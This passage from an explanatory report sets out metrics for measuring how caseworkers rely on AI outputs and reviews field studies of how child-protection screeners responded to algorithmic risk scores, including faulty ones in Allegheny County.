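A caseworker who would have reached the same answer alone still counts as agreeing with the tool. To isolate the tool's influence, researchers ask for a decision before showing the advice and another afterwards. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which the person changes their answer. For numerical judgments, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

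If a child-protection screener puts a family's risk at 30%, sees a score of 70% and moves to 50%, the weight given to the score is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the screener ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it. The weight is undefined when the first estimate already equals the score. An average of 0.5 is ambiguous, because everyone may have moved halfway, or half the staff may have copied the score while the rest ignored it.

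Both measures show how much a score influences a screener, but not whether that influence is appropriate. A screener who moves towards a score based on a merged record gets the same weight as one who moves towards a sound score.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, extend this two-step procedure by taking the correct answer into account. They count only cases in which the person's first decision was right and the advice wrong, or the reverse, because otherwise nobody can tell whose judgment the person followed.

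Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person was wrong, the tool was right and the person ended up right / all cases where the person was wrong and the tool was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person was right, the tool was wrong and the person stayed right / all cases where the person was right and the tool was wrong

Suppose that the caseworker with 200 outputs had recorded a yes-or-no decision on each case first, with these results:

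| First decision | Tool | Final decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 150 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 21 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 |

RAIR is 21/30, or 70%, and RSR is 6/12, or 50%. The totals match the earlier table, but the 14 accepted errors are now split into six cases where the caseworker gave up a right answer for the tool's wrong one and eight where the caseworker had already made the same mistake. RSR leaves out those eight, which is why it is higher than the catch rate of 30%. An agency needs RSR if it is worried that a tool is leading caseworkers to abandon correct judgments, and the catch rate if it is concerned about how many wrong outputs reach the file.

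First decisions also show whether the tool helped. This caseworker was right in 162 cases (81%) alone and in 88.5% with the tool, which was slightly less accurate than the tool by itself.

RAIR and RSR are easy to misread separately. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. Without explanations, participants kept their first answer in 71.87% of cases when the AI was wrong (RSR) and switched in 29.59% when it was right (RAIR). They therefore kept their answer about equally often whether the AI was wrong or right (71.87% and 70.41%). This undermines Schemmer and colleagues' view that the high RSR suggests participants could recognise wrong advice, since people who rarely changed their answers would get a similar score without spotting errors. With explanations, the difference was larger, and participants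 kept their answer in 69.45% of cases when the AI was wrong and 61.13% when it was right. Average reported trust was almost the same in both groups, 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the change.

The main drawback for casework is that caseworkers must first decide without the AI output. Deciding an asylum claim from the transcript and then again with the summary would take longer than deciding it once without a summary. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real workflows include no independent first decision, and that people may anchor on their first decision, so measuring reliance this way can change it. Experiments comparing one-step and two-step workflows test that effect. RAIR and RSR therefore suit a trial on a few dozen files better than permanent monitoring.

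### Signal detection

A catch rate depends on both the ability to detect errors and the willingness to report them, so someone who rejects every output catches every error. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals in noise, measures the two separately. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose applying it to people who oversee AI. Sensitivity is how well someone can detect errors, and response bias is how readily they report one given the same evidence.

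The theory assumes that each output gives the caseworker some impression of wrongness. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two sets overlap, and the caseworker rejects whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Let H be the share of wrong outputs rejected and F the share of right outputs rejected. The function z converts each share into a distance on the bell curve, in standard deviations:

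sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

In the example, H is 6/20, or 0.30, and F is 9/180, or 0.05. So d′ = −0.52 − (−1.64), or about 1.1. A d′ of zero would mean that the caseworker could not distinguish wrong outputs from right ones. The bias c is also about 1.1. Positive values of c mean a lean towards acceptance, and this lean is strong.

A caseworker with this sensitivity can add almost nothing to yes-or-no decisions by becoming more or less suspicious. If a manager told them to be more suspicious and they moved to a neutral threshold with the same sensitivity, they would catch 71% of the wrong outputs, about 14 of the 20, but also reject 29% of the right ones, about 52 of the 180. If every rejected right output became an error, final accuracy would fall to 71%. Under the same assumption, the best possible threshold is more lenient than the caseworker's own and yields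 about 90.3% accuracy, barely above the tool alone. To improve on that, the caseworker needs better evidence about each output, which usually means opening the source.

When rejecting a correct summary takes up only ten minutes of a caseworker's time, a stricter threshold for accepting summaries can be worthwhile because caseworkers catch more errors.

These calculations assume bell curves of equal width, which nobody can confirm from one caseworker's records. They also fail when a rate is 0 or 1. If the caseworker had rejected no correct outputs, for example, z(F) would be infinite, and analysts would have to adjust the counts first.

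### Separating misplaced reliance from poor discrimination

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* gives formulas for distinguishing between relying on a tool too much or too little overall and relying on it in the wrong cases. It defines the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person sides with the tool. In the example, the caseworker's first decision differed from the tool's output 42 times, and the caseworker sided with the tool in 27 of these, or 64%.

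The framework then compares four levels of performance:

- R₀, the better of always following the tool and always keeping the first decision. Here that is the tool's 90%.
- R, the best anyone could do by choosing between the two case by case. Both were wrong in eight cases, so the ceiling is 192 out of 200, or 96%.
- Rₘ, the best anyone could do while siding with the tool as often as this caseworker did. The tool was right in 30 of the 42 disagreements. A perfect chooser limited to 27 would miss three of them and reach 189 out of 200, or 94.5%.
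- B, what the caseworker achieved, 88.5%.

Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀) = 1.5 / 6 = 0.25

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀) = 6 / 6 = 1.0

This caseworker's loss from choosing the wrong cases was four times the loss from siding with the tool at the wrong rate. The two losses add up to more than 1 because the result was below R₀. Under the framework, the caseworker also relied on the tool too little, siding with it in 64% of actual disagreements when the ideal was 71%. The overall agreement rate, 92.5% with a tool that is 90% accurate, would suggest slightly too much reliance.

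Separating reliance loss from discrimination loss matters because they have different remedies. Bansal and colleagues had tested AI advice on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and suspected that explanations failed to help because they led people to over-rely on the AI. The framework's developers reanalysed the data and found that reliance loss was tiny and discrimination loss made up most of the shortfall. Telling those participants to trust the AI less would have barely improved their scores. A second reanalysis, of Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, found that the AI was much better than the participants, so even someone who chose perfectly between their answers and the AI's would have gained little from consulting them. A trial with such a large gap can't show whether human review adds anything, so an agency should check for one before running a trial.

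The 96% ceiling, R, assumes that the details of each case always reveal who is right. The framework therefore treats such a figure as an upper bound. It finds a lower bound by grouping similar cases and testing the best choice for each group on fresh data. It also scores results by payoff, so a serious error can count for more than a trivial one. To use payoffs, an agency would have to state how many wasted hours equal one wrongful refusal. That is uncomfortable, but a plain error count already gives a misspelt street the same weight as a missing account of torture.

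### Records of the checking itself

The measures described so far infer from the results whether caseworkers checked an output. An agency can also record what caseworkers do with an output, although even researchers seldom do this. Raees and Papangelis note that studies introduce methods to make people engage more with AI advice but barely measure how they engage.

Time logs are most useful when the interval is very short. An official who accepts a summary 40 seconds after opening it has not read the 50-page transcript. A long interval is much weaker evidence of checking, since the official may have been on the phone.

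Software can also log which source documents a caseworker opened and how many pages appeared on the screen. This shows whether they could have verified an output, but not whether they read anything. Clicks on cited passages don't show whether the caseworker looked for information the output left out. The number of pages displayed is more informative, provided staff don't read on paper or in another program.

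Caseworkers' edits to AI drafts show which errors they caught, if someone separates factual corrections from changes of wording. Edit counts alone are ambiguous, because many edits may mean a bad tool or a fussy caseworker, and a draft with no edits may have been perfect or unread. Calculating a catch rate also requires a count of the errors caseworkers missed, which edits don't record.

Eye tracking shows which lines a person looked at and whether their gaze moved between the summary and the source, but not whether they compared the two. The method needs special equipment and volunteers, so it is best suited to a laboratory, where it might explain why a screen layout fails.

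Logs of how long caseworkers keep a file open and how many documents they open are also a way of monitoring staff. If managers set a target for either, staff under pressure can leave a file open while they do something else, and the log is no longer a reliable measure of checking. Agencies would do better to analyse these logs by team, keep them out of individual appraisals and tell staff what the software collects.

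### Planted errors and blind re-decision

A planted error is a mistake that an evaluator puts into an output on purpose, such as a changed year, a deleted "not" or a missing period of detention. Because the evaluator knows where the errors are, they can calculate the catch rate without a further audit. Planting is also the most practical way to test whether anyone notices omissions, since the evaluator knows what is missing.

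Measured reliance depends on how realistic and how frequent the test errors are. Evaluators who invent errors may make them too obvious, so it is better to copy mistakes the tool has actually made. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was 86% accurate but chose reviews so that half of the advice participants saw was wrong, which gave them plenty of errors to study. However, people who see an error in every second output may become more alert than people who see one in ten, so such a test may overstate the share of errors that caseworkers catch in practice.

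Planting errors in live casework raises a severe ethical problem, because an unnoticed error could contribute to a wrongful refusal or leave a child at risk, and no applicant has agreed to that. Intercepting the file before the decision takes effect reduces the danger, but it still delays a real person's case and may fail. A defensible test uses fictional or closed files, with personal details removed, that look like ordinary work and from which the software can't issue a decision. Staff should know that such tests take place, but not which files are tests. Knowing this may make them more careful than usual, and the test files take up hours they could spend on real cases.

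Blind re-decision measures reliance without altering the tool's output. A second official decides a sampled case from the source material, without seeing the output or the first decision. When the output is a summary, the second official lists the material facts, and a third person compares the list with the summary that the first official accepted. This reveals omitted facts as well as invented ones. If the comparison uncovers a wrongful refusal, the agency can reopen the case, so people whose cases are sampled may benefit.

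Reading a 50-page transcript and tracing its summary takes 112 minutes, so 100 cases take about 187 hours, not counting the time to resolve differences. This check also can't recover an answer to a question nobody asked at the interview.

Two officials can reach different decisions on the same case without either making an error. Suppose a second official re-decides a set of cases and disagrees with the first in 20% of those where the first used the tool. If the rate is 18% where neither official used it, most of the disagreement is ordinary variation between officials. Without that comparison group, an agency can't tell how much of the disagreement the tool caused.

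### Where nobody knows the right answer

Formulas that score reliance against a right answer only work if someone can supply that answer. Raees and Papangelis observe that researchers have mostly studied accept-or-reject tasks with fixed answers, and that generative outputs often have none. Williams goes further, arguing that statistical methods don't apply to generated legal documents because each is a single piece of writing, whereas evaluators reviewing a fixed set of documents can count how many relevant ones a search missed. That claim is too strong for routine casework, where an agency that produces thousands of summaries of similar interviews can sample them, as long as it first defines which facts count as material.

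For asylum and child protection, the best course is to score the parts of a case that have a correct answer, such as whether the summary matches the transcript. For the decision itself, agencies have only substitutes for a correct answer, and each has its own bias.

Quality scores come from reviewers who grade a sample of decisions. They are quick to produce, and many offices already have them. But reviewers grade what is in the file, so a decision with tidy, fluent reasons can score higher without being any fairer. If reviewers read the same AI summary as the official, they will also miss what it left out.

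Appeals bring in an independent judge. However, people appeal refusals, so wrongful grants rarely appear, and applicants without a lawyer or the energy to continue are missing from the record. Suppose 40 of 100 refused applicants appeal and 15 win. Then 15% of refusals are known to be overturned and 37.5% of appeals succeed, but neither figure measures how many of the other 60 refusals were wrong. A judge may also have new evidence, so the first official could have decided correctly on the file at the time. Appeal results can arrive after the supplier has replaced the model.

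In child protection, an agency can check a decision against whether the child later entered care, but the decision itself affects that outcome. If a screener sends help to a family with a high risk score and no harm follows, the score looks like a false alarm, although the help may have worked. Entry into care is also an official's decision, and an official who saw a high score may have been more likely to make it. Families under investigation have more contact with people who report problems, while harm in a family that nobody visits may never come to light. In asylum cases, agencies rarely learn what happens to people after removal, and those who suffer most are the least able to report it.

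An expert panel can decide sampled cases without the tool and with plenty of time. Its members may still share the agency's habits, and a majority vote makes a disputed answer look certain. The panel should vote separately before discussion and publish how often its members agreed. If two experts agree on 80% of cases, a caseworker who differs from one of them on 20% disagrees no more often than the other expert does. Dropping the disputed cases makes scoring easier but removes the hard cases, where review matters most.

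Langer and colleagues point out that measuring how well people detect unfair outputs also requires choosing a standard of fairness. A caseworker could meet one standard, such as equal refusal rates across nationalities, but fail another, such as equal error rates.

Using several substitute measures together helps when their biases differ. If quality scores rise but so do appeal losses and panel disagreements, the tool is probably improving the paperwork more than the decisions.

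### A set of measures an agency could afford

Acceptance logs, factual corrections and a record of what replaced each rejected output cost little once the software collects them. A short survey twice a year can ask staff to estimate the tool's error rate. The expensive item is the catch rate, because a sample yields information about it only through its wrong outputs. To estimate a catch rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, an agency needs roughly this many wrong outputs:

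n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For a true catch rate of 30% and a margin of ten percentage points, n is 81. The 20 wrong outputs in the worked example fall well short. Six catches out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 52%, too wide a range for judging an individual caseworker. The rarer the errors, the more outputs someone has to check to find 81 of them:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Outputs to check at random |
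|---|---|
| 10% | 810 |
| 5% | 1,620 |
| 2% | 4,050 |
| 1% | 8,100 |

Sampling accepted and rejected outputs separately reduces the number that reviewers must check. Suppose an agency has 10,000 outputs in the same proportions as the example, so staff accepted 9,250 and rejected 750. Reviewers check 400 of the accepted outputs and find about 30 wrong, which implies that staff missed about 700 errors in total. They check 200 of the rejected outputs and find 80 wrong, which implies that staff caught about 300. The estimated catch rate is 300 out of 1,000 errors, or 30%, with a range of about 23% to 39%. That range is slightly narrower than a random sample of 810 outputs would give, and it takes only 600 checks.

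The reviewers have to be very accurate. If they mistakenly marked just 2% of the correct accepted outputs as wrong, the estimate of missed errors would rise from 700 to about 870, and the catch rate would appear to be 26%. A second reviewer should therefore confirm every alleged error. Fully checking 600 asylum summaries at 112 minutes each would take 1,120 hours, while a benefits office checking short policy answers might need a small fraction of that time.

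When fewer than about 2% of outputs are wrong, planting errors in test files is the only practical way to measure the share of errors that caseworkers catch. Results from the same caseworker are not independent, because some people check more carefully than others. If each caseworker receives three planted errors and their results are modestly alike (a correlation of 0.1), a test that would need 81 errors with independent results needs 97, spread over about 33 caseworkers. A smaller random audit should continue, to track the tool's real errors. If 100 audited outputs contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

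When a decision has no right answer, the agency should draw a separate sample of cases and have each one decided again by someone who can't see the first decision. Some cases should also be decided without the tool, for comparison. An agency that can review only a few dozen cases should use them to find out what kinds of failure occur, because so few can't give a reliable failure rate.

Small organisations can't do this alone. Williams reports that New York's documents include instructions for legal aid programmes to track their own error rates, and that at least one judge has improvised reliability tests during a case. An office that handles 500 outputs a year from a tool with a 5% error rate will get about 25 wrong ones. It would need more than three years to collect 81, and the supplier may well have changed the model by then. Such offices would have to pool their audits or require the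 supplier to fund an independent one.

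## How caseworkers use risk scores

The most detailed field evidence on risk scores comes from child-protection agencies in the United States. When a teacher, doctor or relative reports a concern about a child, screeners decide within minutes whether to send an investigator or close the report. A 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey, cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), found that 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare.

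The scores in the main studies run from 1 to 20 and estimate how likely a child is to enter foster care within about two years. In one county, they also estimate how likely another report is. Screeners make the final decision. They often overrode the scores, and in one county they almost never changed a decision after seeing one. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which giving screeners a score reduced injuries to children. Because this happened even though the screeners did not simply follow the score, a low agreement rate is poor evidence that a score is useless.

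### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced its risk score in August 2016. One model predicts whether a child will be placed in foster care, and another predicts whether the child will be reported again. The software runs both models for every child named in a report and displays the highest score. A foster-care score of 18 or more triggers a flag, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report. Screeners also know what the caller said and can read the official records behind the score.

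For more than a year, some of the scores were wrong because database queries returned zero where a family had a history, and the model calculated its score from the zeros. This created an accidental test, on live cases, of how screeners respond to wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared screeners' decisions with both the score on the screen and the score the model should have produced.

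Screeners followed wrong scores less often than right ones. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent investigators to almost 60% of those whose score was too low and to about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. When a flag appeared on the screen, screeners sent investigators 66% of the time, but only 57% of the time if the flag was a mistake.

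De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that screeners could often identify cases where the score underestimated the risk, but a screener who never looked at the score would produce much the same pattern. Suppose a family has six earlier reports, but the query returns zero and the score drops from 17 to 12. The screener reads the six reports and sends an investigator. This decision fits the correct score better than the displayed one, whether the screener spotted an error, thought the model underrated the family's history, or ignored the score. Researchers can't tell from the county's data which of these happened. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that they did not detect it.

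In a later paper with almost the same title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, found that the scoring errors were not random. Other facts about a case partly predicted the size of the error, so families with wrong scores may have differed from families with correct ones in ways that mattered to a screener.

The later paper therefore compares families with the same correct score, and adjusts for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. Its estimates imply that a family whose displayed score was too low had about 1.7 times the odds of an investigation. Once investigated, it also had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened. These families were apparently in more danger than even the correct score indicated, and screeners responded to signs of that danger in the call or the records. The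 results are good evidence that screeners don't follow the scores blindly. They only weakly support the idea that screeners can tell when a score is wrong, and they don't measure how often screeners catch errors.

The evidence on scores that were too high is less reassuring. Only 41 of the 10,946 reports in the later analysis were flagged by mistake. Screeners seemed more likely to investigate these, though this result missed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, and investigators seemed less likely to find that the family needed services. There are too few cases to be sure, but requiring a supervisor's approval may have caused some needless investigations.

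Missing flags were far more common. Of 2,849 reports that should have had a flag, 1,958 didn't show one. Screeners investigated these reports at about the same rate as those with a correct flag, so they were no less careful when the flag was missing.

Screeners responded to the tool. After its launch they investigated 77% of the reports whose correct score merited a flag, up from 65%, while the rate for all other reports fell from 61% to 49%. The overall rate fell less, from 63% to 57%, because the county has a limited number of investigators. Most of the flags never appeared, so they can't explain the whole shift. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the tool may have drawn screeners' attention to historical signs of risk in general.

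Access to the records probably protected families here, because a screener could see the six earlier reports even when the model did not have them. An official who reads only an AI summary cannot check it against the records. Professionals also do not always resist a wrong recommendation. Fogliato and colleagues describe a study of Maryland judges, by Bushway and colleagues, in which human errors had produced incorrect sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high but became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low.

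### Overrides and race

Overrides can correct bad scores, but they can also reflect prejudice. The clearest field example of selective adherence in this literature comes from Kentucky bail hearings, which Albright studied in 2019. Fogliato and colleagues report that the racial gap in detention widened after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and judges in whiter counties followed the scores more.

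Fogliato and colleagues found that screeners in Allegheny County responded to a higher score in much the same way whatever the child's race or the poverty of the neighbourhood. Screeners were still more likely to investigate reports involving Black children than other reports with the same score, but this was equally true before the county introduced the tool.

A separate team, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, combined the county's data with interviews of its screeners. They argued in 2022 that screeners had reduced the racial disparity that the tool would have produced by itself. The county then supplied corrected data, and the team published a rerun within days. The main result held in that rerun, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table shows the rerun's figures beside those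 of the other Allegheny team.

| Analysis | Who decides | Black children investigated | Comparison group investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues | Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| | Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| | The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Staff before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 |
| | Staff with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 |
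| | The tool alone | 66% | 51% | 15 |

The first analysis uses white children as the comparison group, and the second uses reports that name no Black child. Both find a much smaller gap when staff decide than under the automatic rule. In the first, this is partly because the rule would lead to investigations of more families of both races. The second holds the overall rate constant and still finds a gap of 15 points.

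"Reduced" here means smaller than the gap there would have been if the tool had decided alone, which no agency ever allowed. Screeners kept the tool from widening the gap that families experienced, but that gap stayed about the same as before the tool arrived.

The rerun also reversed the accuracy comparison. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff using the tool were right for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate. They add that they found in interviews that screeners were working towards different outcomes from the one the tool predicts, so the tool's target is not a fair measure of staff decisions.

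### Inside the screening meetings in Douglas County

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on verbatim transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports. The transcripts show how screeners reached their decisions, which decision records don't. The county randomly chose which teams could see its new score, so only some of these reports came with one. Teams first read the family's history, then the new report, and discussed both. If they had a score, they opened it only after reaching a view.

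When the score agreed with their decision, caseworkers acknowledged it and moved on. One said, "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite [...] you're good." The researchers never saw anyone question a score that matched the team's decision. This resembles a mild form of selective adherence, though it involves no stereotype. Because staff scrutinised the tool only when it contradicted them, no one would have questioned a wrong score that agreed with a wrong decision.

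Teams found scores in the middle of the range useless for deciding whether to investigate. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also displayed the share of children at each score who later entered foster care, but nobody in the transcripts discussed those percentages. They might have helped a little, since children scoring below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal within two years, and even children with the top score of 20 had only a 35% chance.

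Caseworkers talked most about scores that differed from their own judgment, and nearly all of that discussion was about what was wrong with the tool. They said that it relied too much on history, so a family with no record would score low however serious the new allegation. They suspected that it gave too much weight to certain facts, such as a parent's drinking. They also mentioned information the tool lacked, such as which parent the child was staying with or whether a social worker was already visiting. In one group, which made a game of guessing the score, a caseworker guessed 8, learned that it was 15, and decided to "stick with 8".

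Some of these objections were sound, because the tool was designed to ignore the new allegation. A team that had just read about a new injury knew something important that the score left out. Other objections were guesses. Caseworkers had three hours of training, but some admitted that they had not read the materials, and some wrongly assumed that the score included parents' criminal records. A caseworker who is mistaken about the inputs may discount the score for the wrong reason or count the same fact twice.

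The score changed only two decisions, both from closing the report to taking action. In the first, a team had decided to close an allegation of physical abuse. A score of 16 led one member to argue that they couldn't rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the second, a team had planned to close an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, they alerted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a joint investigation.

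Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether families with higher scores were investigated more often. They found no statistically significant association (p = 0.72), but the sample is too small to rule one out. By their estimate, a family scoring 15 could have anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.8 times the odds of being investigated as a family scoring 5. The transcripts are better evidence, though they come from one county soon after the tool launched, and the staff knew that researchers were recording them.

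Teams spent between one and 40 minutes on each report, with an average of 12.15. On average, they spent 3.06 minutes reviewing the family's history, 4.51 reading the new report and 2.84 on the initial discussion. That leaves less than two minutes for everything else, including any talk about the score. The researchers do not separate reports with and without a score, so we can't tell from the timings whether the tool saved time. According to Grimon and Mills, the larger Douglas County trial found a small reduction in discussion time. A large reduction was unlikely because teams still had to read the history and the report before opening the score.

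### Access only in the morning

A larger county in the western United States launched a similar tool in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, its software could show the score to teams that met in the morning but not to those that met in the afternoon. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this accidental difference to estimate the score's effect. Their dataset has about 130,000 observations from October 2020 to September 2023, each recording one child in one report.

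The researchers report that access to the score had small effects. It made teams less likely to investigate low-risk families and more likely to choose an informal assessment over a formal investigation, with no effect on higher-risk families. The effects faded after the early months, even though teams consulted the score more often over time. The researchers offer three possible explanations: staff had learned from the tool, they had stopped heeding it, or it had become less accurate.

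These results need more caution than the size of the dataset suggests. The main regressions use only 6,845 or about 22,800 observations, because many reports lacked information on who attended the meeting. The paper's abstract describes the ideal analysis, a comparison of how morning and afternoon decisions changed when the tool arrived. But according to the limitations section, the researchers could not do this because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning from afternoon meetings before the launch. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, but we don't know how much of that difference existed before.

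The estimates by risk level also depend on which cases are compared. Investigations of low-risk families drop by about nine percentage points when the researchers compare cases in which a team used the score with cases in which it did not. Teams chose whether to use it, so those cases may have differed from the start. An appendix compares cases by whether the score was available, which is less open to that problem. In that comparison, the drop is only about four points, and the estimates suggest a rise of about five points for high-risk families. "Small and uncertain" is a fair summary of the effect. The claim that effects faded is plausible, but the paper gives no breakdown by period to support it.

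Vaithianathan has an interest in how these tools are judged. Grimon and Mills, who ran a trial of one tool, credit Vaithianathan and colleagues with developing it, and Vaithianathan's research centre helped build the one in Douglas County. This is a reason to read the paper's favourable conclusions carefully, such as that the tool improves decisions overall. Its main finding of modest effects is somewhat easier to believe because it runs against the developer's interest.

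The tool paired each score with a colour from green to red. The researchers also compared families just below and just above each change of colour, whose estimated risks were almost identical. Most changes made no difference, but teams were more likely to investigate, and to investigate formally, when the colour turned from orange to red. Moving from "very low" to "low" unexpectedly reduced investigations. If the red result is real, some staff were responding to the colour as well as to the risk.

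### A trial that measured injuries

None of these studies can show whether children were safer. Later entry into foster care is a poor measure of safety because the agency's own decisions affect it. Grimon and Mills avoided much of this problem by linking child-protection files to hospital records. In their trial (N = 4,681), the screening team could consult a risk score alongside the usual information for a random selection of reported families. Teams chose to consult it in at least 73% of decisions.

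Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group. A broader index of harm, which also covered other signs of abuse and neglect, improved by 0.05 standard deviations. This average improvement is small, but it came mainly from the worst 1% of outcomes. The overall rate of investigation did not change, but teams investigated more of the children who were at greater risk of harm and fewer of those in better health. This did not amount to following the score, because teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores.

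Grimon and Mills propose that a score can help even when teams don't follow it. They analysed the notes that teams wrote during their discussions and found that access to the score changed what the notes covered. Teams with the score seemed to pay more attention to matters outside the model, such as who lived in the household and what had recently changed. The gains were concentrated in complex cases and those in which staff had expressed uncertainty. When a score sums up a long history, a team may spend less of a short meeting looking for that history and more of it discussing the new allegation.

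The explanation is less certain than the injury result, because the trial randomised access to the score, not what staff discussed. Still, managers who looked only at decision logs would have seen no rise in investigations of high-scoring children, and might have concluded that the tool was useless and staff were ignoring it.

In the trial, teams with the score also investigated low-scoring Black children less often, at rates closer to those of other low-scoring children, with no detectable rise in harm. This result is tentative because Black children made up only 4% of the sample. The researchers estimate that staff with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to model the algorithm's performance because including a group in which it decided by itself was neither legal nor practical.

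The results from the Douglas County meetings are compatible with this trial's, though they seem to conflict. In Douglas County, teams opened the score after they had discussed the case, so they could use it only to confirm or question their decision. The mechanism that Grimon and Mills propose requires people to see the score while they are still deciding what to look at. This difference in timing may partly explain the different results, though no one has tested this directly. The Douglas County sample may also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

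### Why staff follow some scores and disregard others

How closely staff follow a score depends partly on how hard it is to depart from it. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report, and investigations of such reports rose. Screeners still got approval to close about a third of the reports that displayed a flag. Douglas County did not require this approval, and its teams kept nearly every decision they had made, although one team worried that a supervisor might overturn its choice "because of the score".

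Accountability can make caseworkers more or less likely to defer to a risk score, depending on what they must explain. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and consider more information, which reduces automation bias. But if an agency asks for reasons only when a caseworker departs from the score, agreeing is safer and quicker. Requiring reasons for every decision means that agreeing no longer saves effort. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could investigate every high-scoring family unless the team explains why not, and they expect group discussion to guard against automation bias. The 41 mistaken flags in Allegheny County are limited evidence that such a rule could also lead to needless visits.

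The agency also faces publicity and blame if a screener closes a report and the child dies, whereas a needless investigation burdens the family but few outsiders hear of it. This may be why both reversals in Douglas County were towards intervention. Eiermann and colleagues note a similar tendency in the larger trial there, where staff with access to scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases but no less likely to close low-risk ones.

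A score also has less influence when it repeats what staff already know. Douglas County teams saw the score just after spending three minutes on the family's history, and many could guess it because it was calculated largely from that history. In Allegheny County, the records contain hundreds of items from several public systems on everyone connected with the child. No screener could weigh them all during a call, so a score that summarized them added more. Middling scores had little effect for the same reason, since a screener who is unsure before seeing a middling score such as 10 is just as unsure afterwards.

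The score predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, but the screener must decide whether the present allegation meets the legal threshold for an investigation and whether an investigation would help. Many apparent overrides are therefore not disagreements with the score. A family can have a high score because of old problems that the agency has already examined, as one Douglas County team argued when it closed a report with a score of 19. Another family may score 2 and have a child with a new, unexplained fracture. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a screener can trust the tool's estimate of long-term risk and still reasonably decide against it, because that risk is only one of the relevant facts.

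Workload also affects how caseworkers use risk scores. Earlier experiments, which Fogliato and colleagues review, found that complex tasks and time pressure can increase overreliance, but busy teams in Douglas County disregarded the score. The results probably differ because people short of time do whatever the procedure makes quickest. A team that has already reached a decision can read out the score and go on to the next family, whereas changing the decision means reopening the discussion. An official who sees the score first and must justify rejecting it in writing saves time by accepting it. Limited capacity also restricts the effect of any score. An agency that can investigate only a fixed number of families may use the score to choose different ones, but it can't investigate everyone with a high score.

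None of the child-protection agencies came close to accepting every score. Their staff had the caller's account, official records and the authority to disagree, and in most agencies a team discussed each case. Officials are more likely to accept nearly every score when they work alone, have only a few minutes and little other information, and must justify only their overrides. This is even more likely if the score puts people in a category that determines what they receive, because the score then amounts to the decision the official is supposed to make.

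Experience may also affect how well screeners compensate for a faulty score. Many of Allegheny County's screeners had learned to read the raw records before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would compensate equally well. Their data end in December 2017, about 16 months after the score was launched, when the experienced screeners were still at work. An agency can't assume that newer staff who have never screened a family without a score would compensate equally well.

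## Whether caseworkers can tell right AI answers from wrong ones

A child-protection screener can compare a risk score with the family's records, but a caseworker who asks a chatbot about a benefit rule often doesn't know the rule, and so has less to judge the answer by. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on how well caseworkers cope with this. The 125 participants worked for nonprofit organisations in the Los Angeles area, helping people apply for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. They advise clients on a dozen or more programmes and do not decide claims.

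### Chatbots of known accuracy

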